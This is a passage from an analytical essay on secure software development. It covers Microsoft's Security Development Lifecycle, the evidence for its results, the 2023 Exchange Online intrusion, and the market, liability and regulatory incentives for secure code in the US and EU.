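The SDL applied to software that handled personal information, connected to a network or ran in an organization. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that this covered about 90 percent of Microsoft's products. The exceptions included games for very young children. Lipner and Howard (2005) explain each step in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. An imaginary feature that displays pictures attached to emails shows how the steps fit together.

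The team first asks the company's central security group for an adviser, called a "security buddy", who stays with the project until release. During design, the team draws up a threat model, which lists what the feature must protect, such as the user's files, and the ways an outsider could reach them. Since anyone can email a picture, the code that decodes picture files is an obvious target. The team may decide to run this code with few privileges, so that an attacker who takes it over can't do much, or to leave rarely used picture formats switched off.

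The programmers then follow coding standards, which include using safer functions for copying text and handling memory. They use static analysis tools to look for mistakes such as buffer overflows. Microsoft ran one of its tools, PREfix, across all of Windows every couple of weeks, and people checked what it flagged. The team also has to fuzz the feature by opening a large number of damaged picture files to see whether any make it crash. Testers must adapt the fuzzing tool to each file format, but fuzzing often finds errors that static analysis misses.

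People also review the code, since the tools can't find everything. Once the feature is complete, the team holds a "security push", a concentrated period of review and testing that includes code carried over from earlier versions.

Two to six months before the software is finished, the central group conducts a Final Security Review. It questions the team and checks how the software would cope with newly discovered attacks on similar products. It also rechecks bugs that the team classified as harmless, which makes sense because a team with a deadline has a reason to call a bug harmless. For a major release, the group also tries to break into the software. Microsoft can't release software covered by the SDL without this review, though the result isn't simply pass or fail.

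Engineers on these products must also take security training every year. Microsoft tracked whether they did and reported each team's progress to senior management.

The SDL addressed several problems found in the studies of programmers. Developers in Gasiba's survey felt that nobody checked whether they followed the guidelines, and Microsoft now checked. Freelancers in the Bonn experiment did far better when the client mentioned security, and the SDL made security an explicit requirement on every project. But it still relied on programmers to write safe code in unsafe languages and on reviewers to catch their mistakes.

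Nobody knows which steps helped most. Lipner and Howard report that the central group ranked threat modeling first and thought attacking the finished product was a poor way to achieve security. This was the opinion of the people running the program, who hadn't yet dropped a single step to see what happened. Howard's *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* says "everything" matters most, on the grounds that Microsoft would cut anything useless. That argument is weak without a test. Lipner advised his eventual successor to be rigorous about what goes into the SDL, because Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles. A requirement that takes each of them an hour a year adds up to about sixteen person-years.

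Howard advised reviewing the oldest code first, whereas Google found flaws concentrated in new code. Both could be right, because the two companies' old code had different histories. Microsoft's was written when most developers knew little about security, and few people had searched it for flaws, while its new code went through the SDL. Android's old code had already been through years of testing and attack.

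### How strong the results are

Microsoft published encouraging figures within a year of the mandate.

| Comparison | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bulletins, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| All Microsoft security bulletins, 2002 and 2004 | 72 | 45 | 38% |
| Exploitable flaws in a fuzzing test, Office 2003 and Office 2010 | 126 | 7 | 94% |

The first two rows come from Naraine. A bulletin announces a repair and can cover several flaws, so fewer bulletins need not mean fewer flaws, but the number of flaws fell too. Howard said in an interview with Microsoft (2005) that Windows Server 2003 had 63 percent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities than Windows 2000 in the first year after release.

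Chance is unlikely to explain the first row. If the two systems had been equally prone to flaws, about 43 of the 86 bulletins would have concerned Windows Server 2003, with a standard deviation of √86/2, or about 4.6. The actual count of 24 is roughly four standard deviations lower. This assumes that bulletins are independent, which is only approximately true.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. The systems' first years were three years apart, and researchers may have searched harder in one than in the other. Customers may have adopted one system faster, which would have given attackers and researchers more reason to study it. Leaving services off by default also makes some flaws less severe without making them less common, and the 63 percent figure covers only severe flaws. Customers benefit either way, but part of the improvement may not reflect better code. A fairer comparison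 would count the flaws reported in both systems during the same year, ideally alongside a system from a competitor that hadn't changed its methods.

Microsoft also compared bulletins for SQL Server and Exchange Server over equal periods before and after an update that followed a security push. Each comparison has the advantage of following a single product. But if flaws have a half-life of 2.5 years, as in the earlier example, about 43 percent fewer would be found in any two-year period than in the two years before, even without a push. A smaller drop would therefore not be evidence that the push had worked.

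The figures are also better evidence for an expensive emergency effort than for the SDL, the routine that replaced it. Microsoft released Windows Server 2003 in April 2003, more than a year before the SDL took effect. The system had been through the training, the halt and an early version of the final review. The first products to go through the whole SDL, including SQL Server 2005, appeared in November 2005.

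Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims, because the numbers were small and the periods short. They were less cautious in their conclusion, where they wrote that experience indicates the SDL is effective.

The Office figures are probably the best evidence for the SDL itself. Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, fuzzed several versions of Office, and Lipner gives his results in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Applying the same kind of test to each version removes much of the problem of changing attention. But Microsoft had been fuzzing its own products for years by then, so it had already looked for the type of flaw that Kaminsky's test could find. Lipner also gives the starting figure as 126 in one interview and almost a hundred in the other.

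The evidence suggests that Microsoft's software became substantially safer and that the company's efforts caused a good part of the improvement, but it doesn't support a precise figure. Memory errors still caused most of Microsoft's vulnerabilities in the years after the mandate, which suggests that the mandate was less effective against them than a memory-safe language would have been.

### How far other companies followed

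Microsoft wanted other companies to copy the SDL. It published the book, released PREfast and other tools to outside developers in 2005, and had made the SDL public by 2008. Lipner also chaired SAFECode, an association of software makers that promotes secure development.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a recurring study, is the longest record of how far such programs spread. Consultants interview companies about which security activities they carry out, many of which resemble steps in the SDL. The first edition, in 2009, covered nine companies, including Microsoft and Google, and listed 110 activities. The number of companies rose to 67 in 2013 and 120 in 2018, then leveled off, with 130 in 2023 and 121 in the early 2025 edition, which listed more than 120 activities.

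Between 2009 and 2018 the number of participants doubled about every two and a half years. It would be a mistake to read the whole series as an S-shaped diffusion curve, though it looks a little like one. Companies volunteer for the assessment, the consultants behind it have services to sell, and each edition leaves out assessments that have become too old. The plateau may therefore reflect demand for the assessment more than security practice. Participants also tend to be large companies that already have a security group, and a little over a hundred companies is a tiny share of those that write software.

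BSIMM records which security activities a company does but doesn't measure whether its code has fewer flaws. A company can get credit for static analysis by running a tool on one important product, even if most of its developers never see a warning. In Witschey's survey, published eleven years after the SDL became mandatory, most developers still made little or no use of security tools. The SDL seems to have become a model for security specialists in large companies well before it reached ordinary programmers elsewhere.

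### Whether it lasted at Microsoft

Howard warned that without continuing training, skills and urgency might fade. The formal structure lasted, with Microsoft revising the SDL every six months at first and later every year. Teams outside Windows complained that it was too specific to Windows, so the company adapted it to other products, and later to cloud services.

In 2014 Microsoft moved the Trustworthy Computing group, which had run the program centrally, into its cloud division. Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) that he had designed the change himself and that it didn't mean any loss of commitment. The group kept responsibility for the SDL across the company. Charney's reason for the move was sensible. Microsoft had designed its security process for boxed products released every three years, and he thought this was no longer enough for services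 that changed constantly.

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board assessed that the hackers were affiliated with China. According to its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), they had obtained a secret key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's login system used such keys to sign tokens, the digital passes that prove who a user is, so the hackers could use the key to sign their own tokens.

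Several mistakes made this possible. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing old keys by hand that year after a large outage and hadn't finished a system to replace them automatically. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government mailboxes as well. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using a detailed activity log that customers got only if they paid extra. Microsoft then publicly described how the hackers had probably got the key, learned soon afterwards that it had no evidence for this, and took six months to correct the statement.

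Better coding might have prevented the flaw that let the key open government mailboxes. Most of the other mistakes concerned how Microsoft ran its service. Even if programmers had followed every coding rule in the SDL, a manager could still have postponed replacing an old key. The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It quoted Gates's memo at length and found that the company "has drifted away from this ethos". It recommended that Microsoft consider putting new cloud features aside until it had made substantial security improvements, which is close to what Gates had ordered in 2002.

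One could object that the Board inferred the culture of a huge company from two intrusions, the second of which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, and a series of management decisions. It didn't measure how carefully programmers worked or whether their code had become worse. Its best evidence is a comparison with other cloud providers, which had learned from attacks on login systems in 2009 and by 2023 had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft and these providers faced much the same threat, so technical difficulty can't fully explain the difference.

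Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security first when it conflicted with other priorities, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort up to April 2025 at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for eleven months. That is about 31,000 person-years, around fifteen times the effort in 2002, when 11,000 engineers worked for ten weeks.

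Microsoft called its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected a similar claim because Microsoft hadn't stopped development of its main products, as it had in 2002. The objection has some force, because halting development forces a company to give something up. A very large company can add thousands of person-years of security work without slowing the teams that build new features. But a halt would have been much harder for Microsoft in 2024, when customers were using its services every minute of the day.

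Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) shows mixed results, with three objectives listed as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) gives the total as 28 in April 2025. If that total hasn't changed, ten objectives don't fit any of these descriptions. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that a phishing-resistant login method protects 99.97 percent of user-device pairings, and that more than 99 percent of full-time employees completed mandatory security training. Default settings now stop 83 percent of Microsoft's pipelines, the automated systems that build software, from fetching components from unapproved sources.

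These measures seem worthwhile, and the last one addresses a risk that SolarWinds made famous. But most of them count safeguards Microsoft has installed, and all come from the company itself. A decline in serious breaches over several years would be better evidence. An outside body such as the Board could also check the figures, but in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the Board's members.

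### When an incident produces a lasting mandate

Microsoft had a strong reason to act in 2002 because it wrote the vulnerable code and its customers could leave. Users of its web server, IIS, could switch to Apache, which was popular and free. In the other incidents, the people who suffered the damage often couldn't fix its cause. Equifax and the many companies that used Log4j depended on code that other people had written. OpenSSL's maintainers could change their code, but they had no large revenue to lose and no staff to direct, so money from other companies was probably more useful to them than a mandate.

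A bad incident also seems to change practice more when a remedy already exists. By January 2002 Microsoft had a security team, a textbook and early tools, and it had tried halting work on .NET, so Gates could approve work that employees already knew how to start. Practical advice was scarce when Shostack posted his guidelines, so if Code Red had struck in 1996, Gates might have written the same memo with little to put in it. The Morris worm came even earlier, but people could immediately start reporting flaws to a response center.

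Even with these advantages, and with Slammer and Blaster as reminders of why the work mattered, Microsoft took another two and a half years to go from the memo to the mandate. The halt drew more attention, but the routine lasted longer because it didn't depend on people staying frightened. Reviewers from outside the product team had to review each product before release, and managers could see which teams had fallen behind.

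The routine didn't protect Microsoft when it stopped replacing old keys after an outage. Mandates cover the risks their writers had in mind, so somebody has to extend them as the business changes. That costs money in years when nothing has gone wrong, so a manager has to value security for its own sake or expect consequences for neglecting it.

This explanation rests heavily on one company, Microsoft, which is famous in this field partly because its mandate lasted. Companies that announced a similar program after an attack and quietly dropped it are much harder to find. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to follow every large software maker that suffered a serious attack and record which ones still required independent review ten years later. BSIMM can't supply this data because companies choose whether to take part. Until somebody collects it, the Microsoft case is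 safer to use as proof that an incident can produce a lasting mandate than as a guide to how often one will.

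## Markets, liability and regulation

Customers, courts and regulators could all give managers reason to fear neglecting security, but for most of the past thirty years none did so reliably. Customers couldn't see how secure a product was, contracts and legal doctrine kept most victims from suing its maker, and regulators mostly left programming alone. After SolarWinds, the US government began to set security conditions for its suppliers, but it made the main one optional in January 2026. The European Union has gone much further, though most of its new duties don't apply until December 2027.

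### Why buyers didn't demand secure software

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty does. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks suffered much less, although they spent less on security. This pattern is what one would expect if banks take more care when they bear the losses, though a comparison of four countries is not a controlled experiment.

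Software makers have mostly been in the same position as the British banks, because much of the harm from a flaw falls on their customers and on people who never chose the product. Most of the 147 million people whose data was exposed in the Equifax breach weren't Equifax's customers and couldn't take their business elsewhere. Anderson repeats a related point from the economist Hal Varian, that a computer owner might pay $100 to protect his own machine but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using it against somebody else.

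Makers also have a reason to hurry. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, it often becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and customers find it hard to switch, so these markets tend to have one big winner. Suppose two companies each have a 50 percent chance of winning a market worth $100 million in profit, and one can raise its chance to 70 percent by skipping security work and releasing six months early. Skipping the work raises its expected profit by $20 million, so it will do so unless it expects the resulting flaws to cost it more than that. Anderson describes the attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets. A new platform also has to attract outside developers, who dislike security rules that make their work harder.

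Buyers could still reward careful companies if they could recognize them. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's model of used cars to explain what happens when they can't. A market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a customer who can't tell which of two programs uses parameterized queries won't pay extra for the one that does.

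Independent testing ought to help, but who pays for it matters. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products it meant to rely on. Under a later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory. Vendors could then look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the approach satisfactory in none. Disputes are a biased sample, because people don't call in experts when evaluations go well, but vendors do have the incentive he describes.

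He wrote that companies often disable features in the cheap version of a product so that customers who can afford more will pay for the better one. Microsoft's handling of logs later fit this account closely. The log that revealed the 2023 intrusion into its email service was a paid extra, and Microsoft agreed to give more customers such logs for free only after the intrusion became public.

Microsoft's halt in 2002 seems to be an exception, because its failure was unusually public and its customers had a free substitute. Few buyers of database software or credit bureau services were in that position.

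### Share prices after breaches and vulnerability announcements

Investors might punish a company even if its customers don't. Economists test this with event studies, which compare a company's share price after some news with what the market would have predicted:

```
abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)
```

The constants a and b describe how the share usually moves with the market. If a is close to zero and b is 1.2, one would expect the share to fall 1.2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. If the share falls 2.5 percent instead, the abnormal return is −1.3 percent.

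Katherine Campbell, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Alessandro Acquisti each led an early study of security or privacy breaches. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal studied announcements of vulnerabilities in 18 software makers' products, which bears more directly on whether investors reward secure code.

| Study | Sample | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues, 2003 | 43 breaches | −5.5% where confidential data was exposed, no significant effect otherwise |
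| Cavusoglu and colleagues, 2004 | 66 breaches | −2.1% over two days |
| Acquisti and colleagues, 2006 | 79 privacy breaches | −0.6% |
| Telang and Wattal, 2007 | 147 vulnerability announcements | −0.6% |

An effect of 0.6 percent is hard to see in any single case. If a share's unexplained daily movement is typically about 2 percent, the average over 147 announcements has a standard error of 2/√147, or 0.16 percent, so the study could detect the effect. With 43 events, the standard error is about 0.3 percent, and the same effect would be barely detectable. This helps explain why the smaller studies disagree.

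Telang and Wattal put the average loss at $0.86 billion per announcement. That average can't apply to every flaw, so the incentive is weaker than it suggests. Microsoft issued 72 security bulletins in 2002, and if each had permanently cost it 0.6 percent of its value, the company would have lost about 35 percent of its value in a year. Studies of this kind have mostly relied on events that reached the press, and investors who expect a steady stream of flaws have already allowed for them in the share price.

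Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?* reports a larger figure from a conference talk. The speaker, Hernández, found that share prices fell 4 percent on average after a company disclosed a vulnerability, that affected companies recovered within a month, and that 40 percent saw no effect. The recovery is hard to verify because a price can return to its old level for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Daily movements of 2 percent add up to about 9 percent over a month of trading, more than twice the original fall.

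Investors do react when a software flaw is announced, but usually only slightly. Telang and Wattal found bigger losses when the maker had no patch ready at the time of the announcement. A manager who follows the share price would therefore learn to prepare patches quickly, which is cheaper than changing how thousands of programmers write code. The share price also reflects what shareholders expect to lose, so if customers and third parties bear most of the damage, a small fall may accurately forecast how little the maker will have to pay.

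### Why victims rarely recover their losses from the maker

A business that loses money because of faulty software has usually accepted a license agreement written by the software maker's lawyers. These agreements commonly provide the software "as is" and limit damages to its price. In *Mortenson v. Timberline Software*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 2000, a building contractor had used Timberline's program to calculate a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. The court still enforced the license, which limited the contractor's compensation to the license fee.

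A victim with no contract has to sue for negligence, but under the economic loss rule, which most US states apply in some form, a person who has suffered only financial harm generally can't recover it that way. If a flaw in a ventilator kills a patient, the family can sue. If a theft of card numbers forces a bank to replace a million cards at $5 each, the bank generally can't recover the $5 million, because nobody was injured and no property was damaged. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a claim of this kind that Sovereign Bank had brought against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club after thieves took card data from the retailer's systems.

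The rule is sensible because one mistake can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people, and two companies can divide such risks in a contract. That reasoning works badly for someone whose data is held by a company they have never dealt with. Some courts have accepted this. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court allowed employees of UPMC, a hospital operator, to sue it over stolen personal data even though their losses were financial.

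The victim must also show that a particular flaw caused the loss, which is hard when a criminal committed the theft and may have left few traces. Only about 4 percent of reported US data breaches have led to a federal court case, and most of those cases are against the organization that lost the data rather than the company that wrote its software.

A contract doesn't always protect a software maker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. A Georgia judge ruled in May 2025 that Delta could pursue a claim of gross negligence, which may allow it to avoid the liability limits in its contract. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. This accusation is unusually simple, and the case concerns a crash rather than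 an attack.

The US government has had more success than private victims. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission accused the phone maker HTC of failing to train its engineers in security and ignoring well-known secure coding practices. HTC agreed to fix its phones and accept outside security assessments every two years for twenty years, but paid no fine. In 2025 the DNA-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws and misrepresented their security. Such cases are too rare to worry most software companies much.

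### What counts as careful programming

Even if a case gets past all this, the court has to decide whether the maker was careless, and it can't infer that from a flaw alone. Anderson explains why with an imaginary program that has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours in a year can expect to find one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours has only a 1 percent chance of finding that same bug. Anderson gives the chance as 10 percent, but on his figures that would take 100 million hours.

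A careful maker can thus spend heavily on testing and still release a program that one determined person can break into. But Anderson also notes that a single change can remove many bugs, and suggests that a new compiler might eliminate all buffer overflows of a certain kind. It's much easier to call a maker careless for not using a fix like that than for missing one bug in a million.

American judges often describe negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

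```
B < P × L
```

Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would cost less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a company could replace 200 unsafe database queries at 15 minutes each. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $5,000. If it lowers the yearly risk of a $2 million breach by one percentage point, it saves an expected $20,000 a year, and the company is negligent if it leaves the queries alone. Now suppose that rewriting an old C program in Rust would reduce the same risk by the same amount but cost $10 million. The company would not be negligent for declining to do it. But if the flaw would let attackers into 1,000 customers at once, each losing $2 million, the expected saving is $20 million a year and the rewrite becomes the reasonable choice. The result depends on whose losses the court counts and on probabilities that nobody knows well.

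Courts could avoid this calculation if an expert body wrote down what careful programming requires. The obvious candidate in the US is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurements and standards. Choi recounts in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* how the agency tried and largely gave up.

The Brooks Act of 1965 instructed the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform federal standards for data processing. In the first ten years, the agency spent nearly four-fifths of its budget for this work on standards and guidelines, and published 27 standards. Most covered simple matters such as magnetic tape, punch cards and codes for counties. A new standard took about three years to develop internally and five years with an outside industry group.

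The agency's standards for programming languages are an example of what went wrong. In 1972 it made COBOL, a language for business programs, its first federal standard language. This was useful at first, because the agency tested different vendors' compilers to check that they treated the same COBOL program consistently, which they often didn't. COBOL became the leading language in federal computing. But the agency didn't adopt standards for FORTRAN and BASIC, which were also well established, until 1980, or for C until 1991. For a time the government was supposed to use only approved languages. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple chose newer languages that could do more, other agencies increasingly ignored the restriction, and the standards agency dropped it by the mid-1980s. It had expected federal purchasing power to lead the industry to adopt its standards. Instead the government stopped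 writing most of its own software and bought commercial products.

The agency also tried to standardize all of software development, with guidance on design, testing and maintenance. Choi finds that its standards became less valuable as the task became more complex. Encryption was the main success. When he counted, six of the nine standards still in force concerned encryption, and almost all those on other subjects had gone. NIST's modern publications on cybersecurity and software development are voluntary frameworks that let companies choose their own methods. Choi concludes that a single standard of reasonable care for software may not exist, and that lawmakers who refer to NIST's frameworks hoping to find one will be disappointed.

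His history is a good reason to avoid a detailed official manual for writing software, but a weaker reason to avoid all fixed rules. The language standards were meant mainly to let programs run on different machines, and they failed because better languages kept arriving. But the advice to keep a user's text apart from a database command has barely changed in 25 years. A ban on building queries by joining strings would be a narrow rule, much closer to an encryption standard than to a theory of good software development.

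### The argument over liability with safe harbors

Supporters of software liability want the maker to pay because it can usually prevent a flaw more cheaply than its customers can cope with one. One programmer can fix an unsafe query in fifteen minutes, while thousands of customers can do little except install patches. Because companies fear endless lawsuits, many proposals include a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it followed specified practices.

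Ohio has had a law of this type since 2018, though it covers data breaches rather than defective software. A business with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's, gets a defense against certain lawsuits. Choi regards the law as central to the argument that NIST's work could supply a legal baseline. But he objects that frameworks which permit very different practices don't help a court much in judging whether a particular company was careful.

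In 2024 Jim Dempsey, a lawyer and policy scholar at Berkeley and Stanford, proposed a partial solution to this problem. The law would hold software makers liable for a short list of well-understood flaws, and protect them from liability for more obscure ones if they had followed a sound development process. SQL injection would belong on the list because it has an easy and reliable fix. A company whose new encryption system had a subtle design error could defend itself by showing that it had followed a sound process.

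Opponents worry that big companies would cope much better than small ones. Suppose showing compliance costs $200,000 a year in audits, legal advice and paperwork. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $2 million. Large companies could also negotiate better insurance and survive losing a lawsuit. A law meant to improve software could then leave customers with fewer suppliers to choose from, which would weaken the market pressure that worked on Microsoft in 2002.

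That danger is serious, but it depends heavily on what the law requires. Writing a parameterized query costs a small company no more than it costs a large one. The cost comes from proving good practice to outsiders, so a short list of forbidden flaws would be less of a burden than a large compliance program. A safe harbor can also encourage the wrong work, because a company that earns protection by keeping records of its process may put its effort into the records.

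Open-source software presents a different problem, because a volunteer who gives a library away has no revenue from which to pay damages and would reasonably stop publishing it if strangers could sue. Most proposals therefore put the responsibility on the company that builds the library into a commercial product. That company can inspect the library, pay its maintainers or choose another one. This could bring money to maintainers who have never been paid, but it could also burden them with thousands of questionnaires from corporate lawyers. Exempting volunteers also does nothing to fix the flaws in hobby projects.

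### American rules and their withdrawal

The US government began by using its power as a customer. President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 after the SolarWinds attack, and in 2022 NIST published its Secure Software Development Framework. The White House budget office then told agencies to collect a signed attestation that the supplier followed certain practices from the framework.

CISA issued the final form in March 2024. A senior officer of the company had to state that it developed its software in a protected environment, tried to keep its supply of components trustworthy, kept records of where they came from, and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. A knowingly false statement could be a crime. But the company didn't have to report how many flaws the tools found or what share of them it fixed, so it could sign truthfully and still sell a product with many database queries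 built by joining strings.

Biden's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023 went further, calling for a law to make software companies liable when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The law would have included a safe harbor for companies that followed good practices and exempted volunteers whose code ended up in other people's products. Congress never passed such a law.

CISA had no power to impose rules on software makers in general, so it asked them for voluntary commitments. In May 2024, 68 companies signed its Secure by Design pledge, and more than 200 others joined later. They agreed to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including fewer default passwords, wider use of two-step login and a reduction in whole classes of vulnerability such as SQL injection. The last goal is one of the few official measures aimed directly at how programmers write code.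 Each company chose how to measure its progress.

Four days before he left office in January 2025, Biden ordered a tougher version of the attestation system. Suppliers would have had to submit machine-readable statements with supporting evidence, and CISA would have checked them and published the results, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump White House issues executive order on cybersecurity*. The order would also have written the attestations into the government's general purchasing rules, according to National Law Review. CISA's checks would have fixed the form's greatest weakness, because someone outside the company would have compared its claims with evidence.

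The system never started. *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), President Trump's order of June 6, deleted both subsections. It kept NIST's work on guidance, with a December 2025 deadline for a preliminary update of the development framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes a wider shift in which the government handed cybersecurity responsibilities to industry or removed them.

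In January 2026 the budget office's director then rescinded the requirement for the original form in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), which called the requirement "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still use the form and ask suppliers for a list of a product's components, but each agency now decides for itself what assurance it needs. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), expect this to create more uncertainty for suppliers, who could previously prepare for a single process.

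Vought is right that nobody had proved the attestations worked. But agencies began collecting them only in 2024, less than two years before he ended the requirement, and nobody had set up a comparison that could have shown whether they worked. His complaint that the form rewarded compliance over real security work also has some merit, given what it asked. Seven months before Vought ended the requirement, Trump had deleted a plan meant to address that problem.

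Federal strategy has also dropped the proposal for liability. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 departs from the 2023 plan to shift liability toward software developers. The new strategy still includes a promise to "address liability", quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, but it appears in a sentence about easing regulation, so it more plausibly means protecting companies from lawsuits than exposing them to more.

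The pledge still formally exists, but Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead CISA's campaign, left the agency in April 2025. CISA continued to publish advice. American software companies can still lose a government contract or face action from the FTC, but no general federal rule requires them to write secure code.

### European rules

The EU has chosen to regulate products before sale and to make it easier for victims to get compensation afterwards. The Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The revised Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985, and each state must write it into national law.

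| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Most software and connected devices sold in the EU | Products of all kinds, now expressly including software |
| Who enforces it | National regulators | Injured people, in court |
| Main consequence | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and removal from the market | Compensation, without proof of negligence |
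| Key dates | Reporting from September 11, 2026; main duties from December 11, 2027 | National laws due by December 9, 2026 |

The Act requires makers to assess security risks during design, to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. It applies to companies anywhere that sell in the EU. It excludes cars, medical devices and some other products that have their own rules, as well as many purely online services.

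When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more details within 72 hours and deliver a final report within 14 days of having a fix. These duties also cover products sold before the rest of the Act applies. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would let companies file several kinds of incident report through one portal but would not postpone the Act.

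Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but those that make more sensitive products, such as firewalls, may need an outside examiner. Anderson's worry about laboratories that vendors choose and pay applies to these examiners, although regulators can also inspect products themselves. The EU has asked its standards bodies for about forty technical standards to make the law's broad duties specific. NIST failed at a task close to this one, and the European bodies have only a few years to complete it. If the standards are late or vague, companies will have to guess what counts as adequate security under the law.

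Lawmakers changed the Act considerably after open-source developers protested. It exempts people who publish free software outside a business. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. Small companies also get some relief, including freedom from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €600 million is €15 million, so in theory a company with sales of €10 million could be fined more than a year's revenue. Such a fine is very unlikely, because regulators have to take a company's size into account.

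In the WordPress market, the rules cover companies that sell plugins to European customers, but not hobbyists who give them away. A free plugin that exists to attract buyers for a paid version is probably covered, though regulators and courts will have to settle many cases like this.

The liability directive removes several obstacles that American victims face. A maker can't use a license to exclude its liability to an injured person, or reduce what it owes because a hacker also contributed to the harm. A claimant who shows that a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage can ask the court to presume that the product was defective. Once the Act's main duties apply, a breach of them may therefore help a victim win.

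Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. If an attacker uses SQL injection to break into a home storage service and destroys a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, but if he copies and publishes them, the family would have to rely on privacy law instead. A company that loses €1 million in sales because of the same flaw cannot claim under the directive. The directive would not have covered most of the direct losses of the 2,769 organizations hit by the 2023 file-transfer campaign.

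Germany's justice ministry published a draft of its law implementing the directive in September 2025. EU states often miss deadlines for turning directives into national law, and a delay would matter here because a person generally can't use a directive against a private company until the state has done so. The new rules cover only products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so the old directive still applies to older ones.

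### Whether any rule has changed how people write code

The best evidence that a law changed behavior in this field comes from breach notification laws. Beginning with California in 2003, US states required organizations to tell people when their data had been exposed. The states acted at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare states that had such a law with those that didn't yet. In 2011 they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent. Some of that reduction may have come from victims checking their accounts more carefully after a warning, and the researchers didn't look at code.

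No comparable estimate exists for the federal attestations or for CISA's pledge. Several companies that signed the pledge have published progress reports, but signing was voluntary, and some had planned the improvements anyway. Google and Microsoft had already shown that large companies can improve without regulation, so the harder test of a rule is whether it gets a company to improve that would otherwise do nothing.

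The European Act may offer such a test, but the first numbers will be easy to misread. Reports of exploited flaws should increase after September 2026 simply because makers will have to file them. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world would not isolate the Act's effect either, since companies usually sell the same program everywhere. Researchers could instead compare covered products with exempt ones. Suppose the share with SQL injection flaws falls from 30 to 20 percent among covered products and from 30 to 26 percent among exempt ones. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the Act would account for about six of the ten percentage points. Researchers would have to start scanning a fixed sample of both groups well before December 2027, because companies that expect to need compliant products by then will change them in advance.

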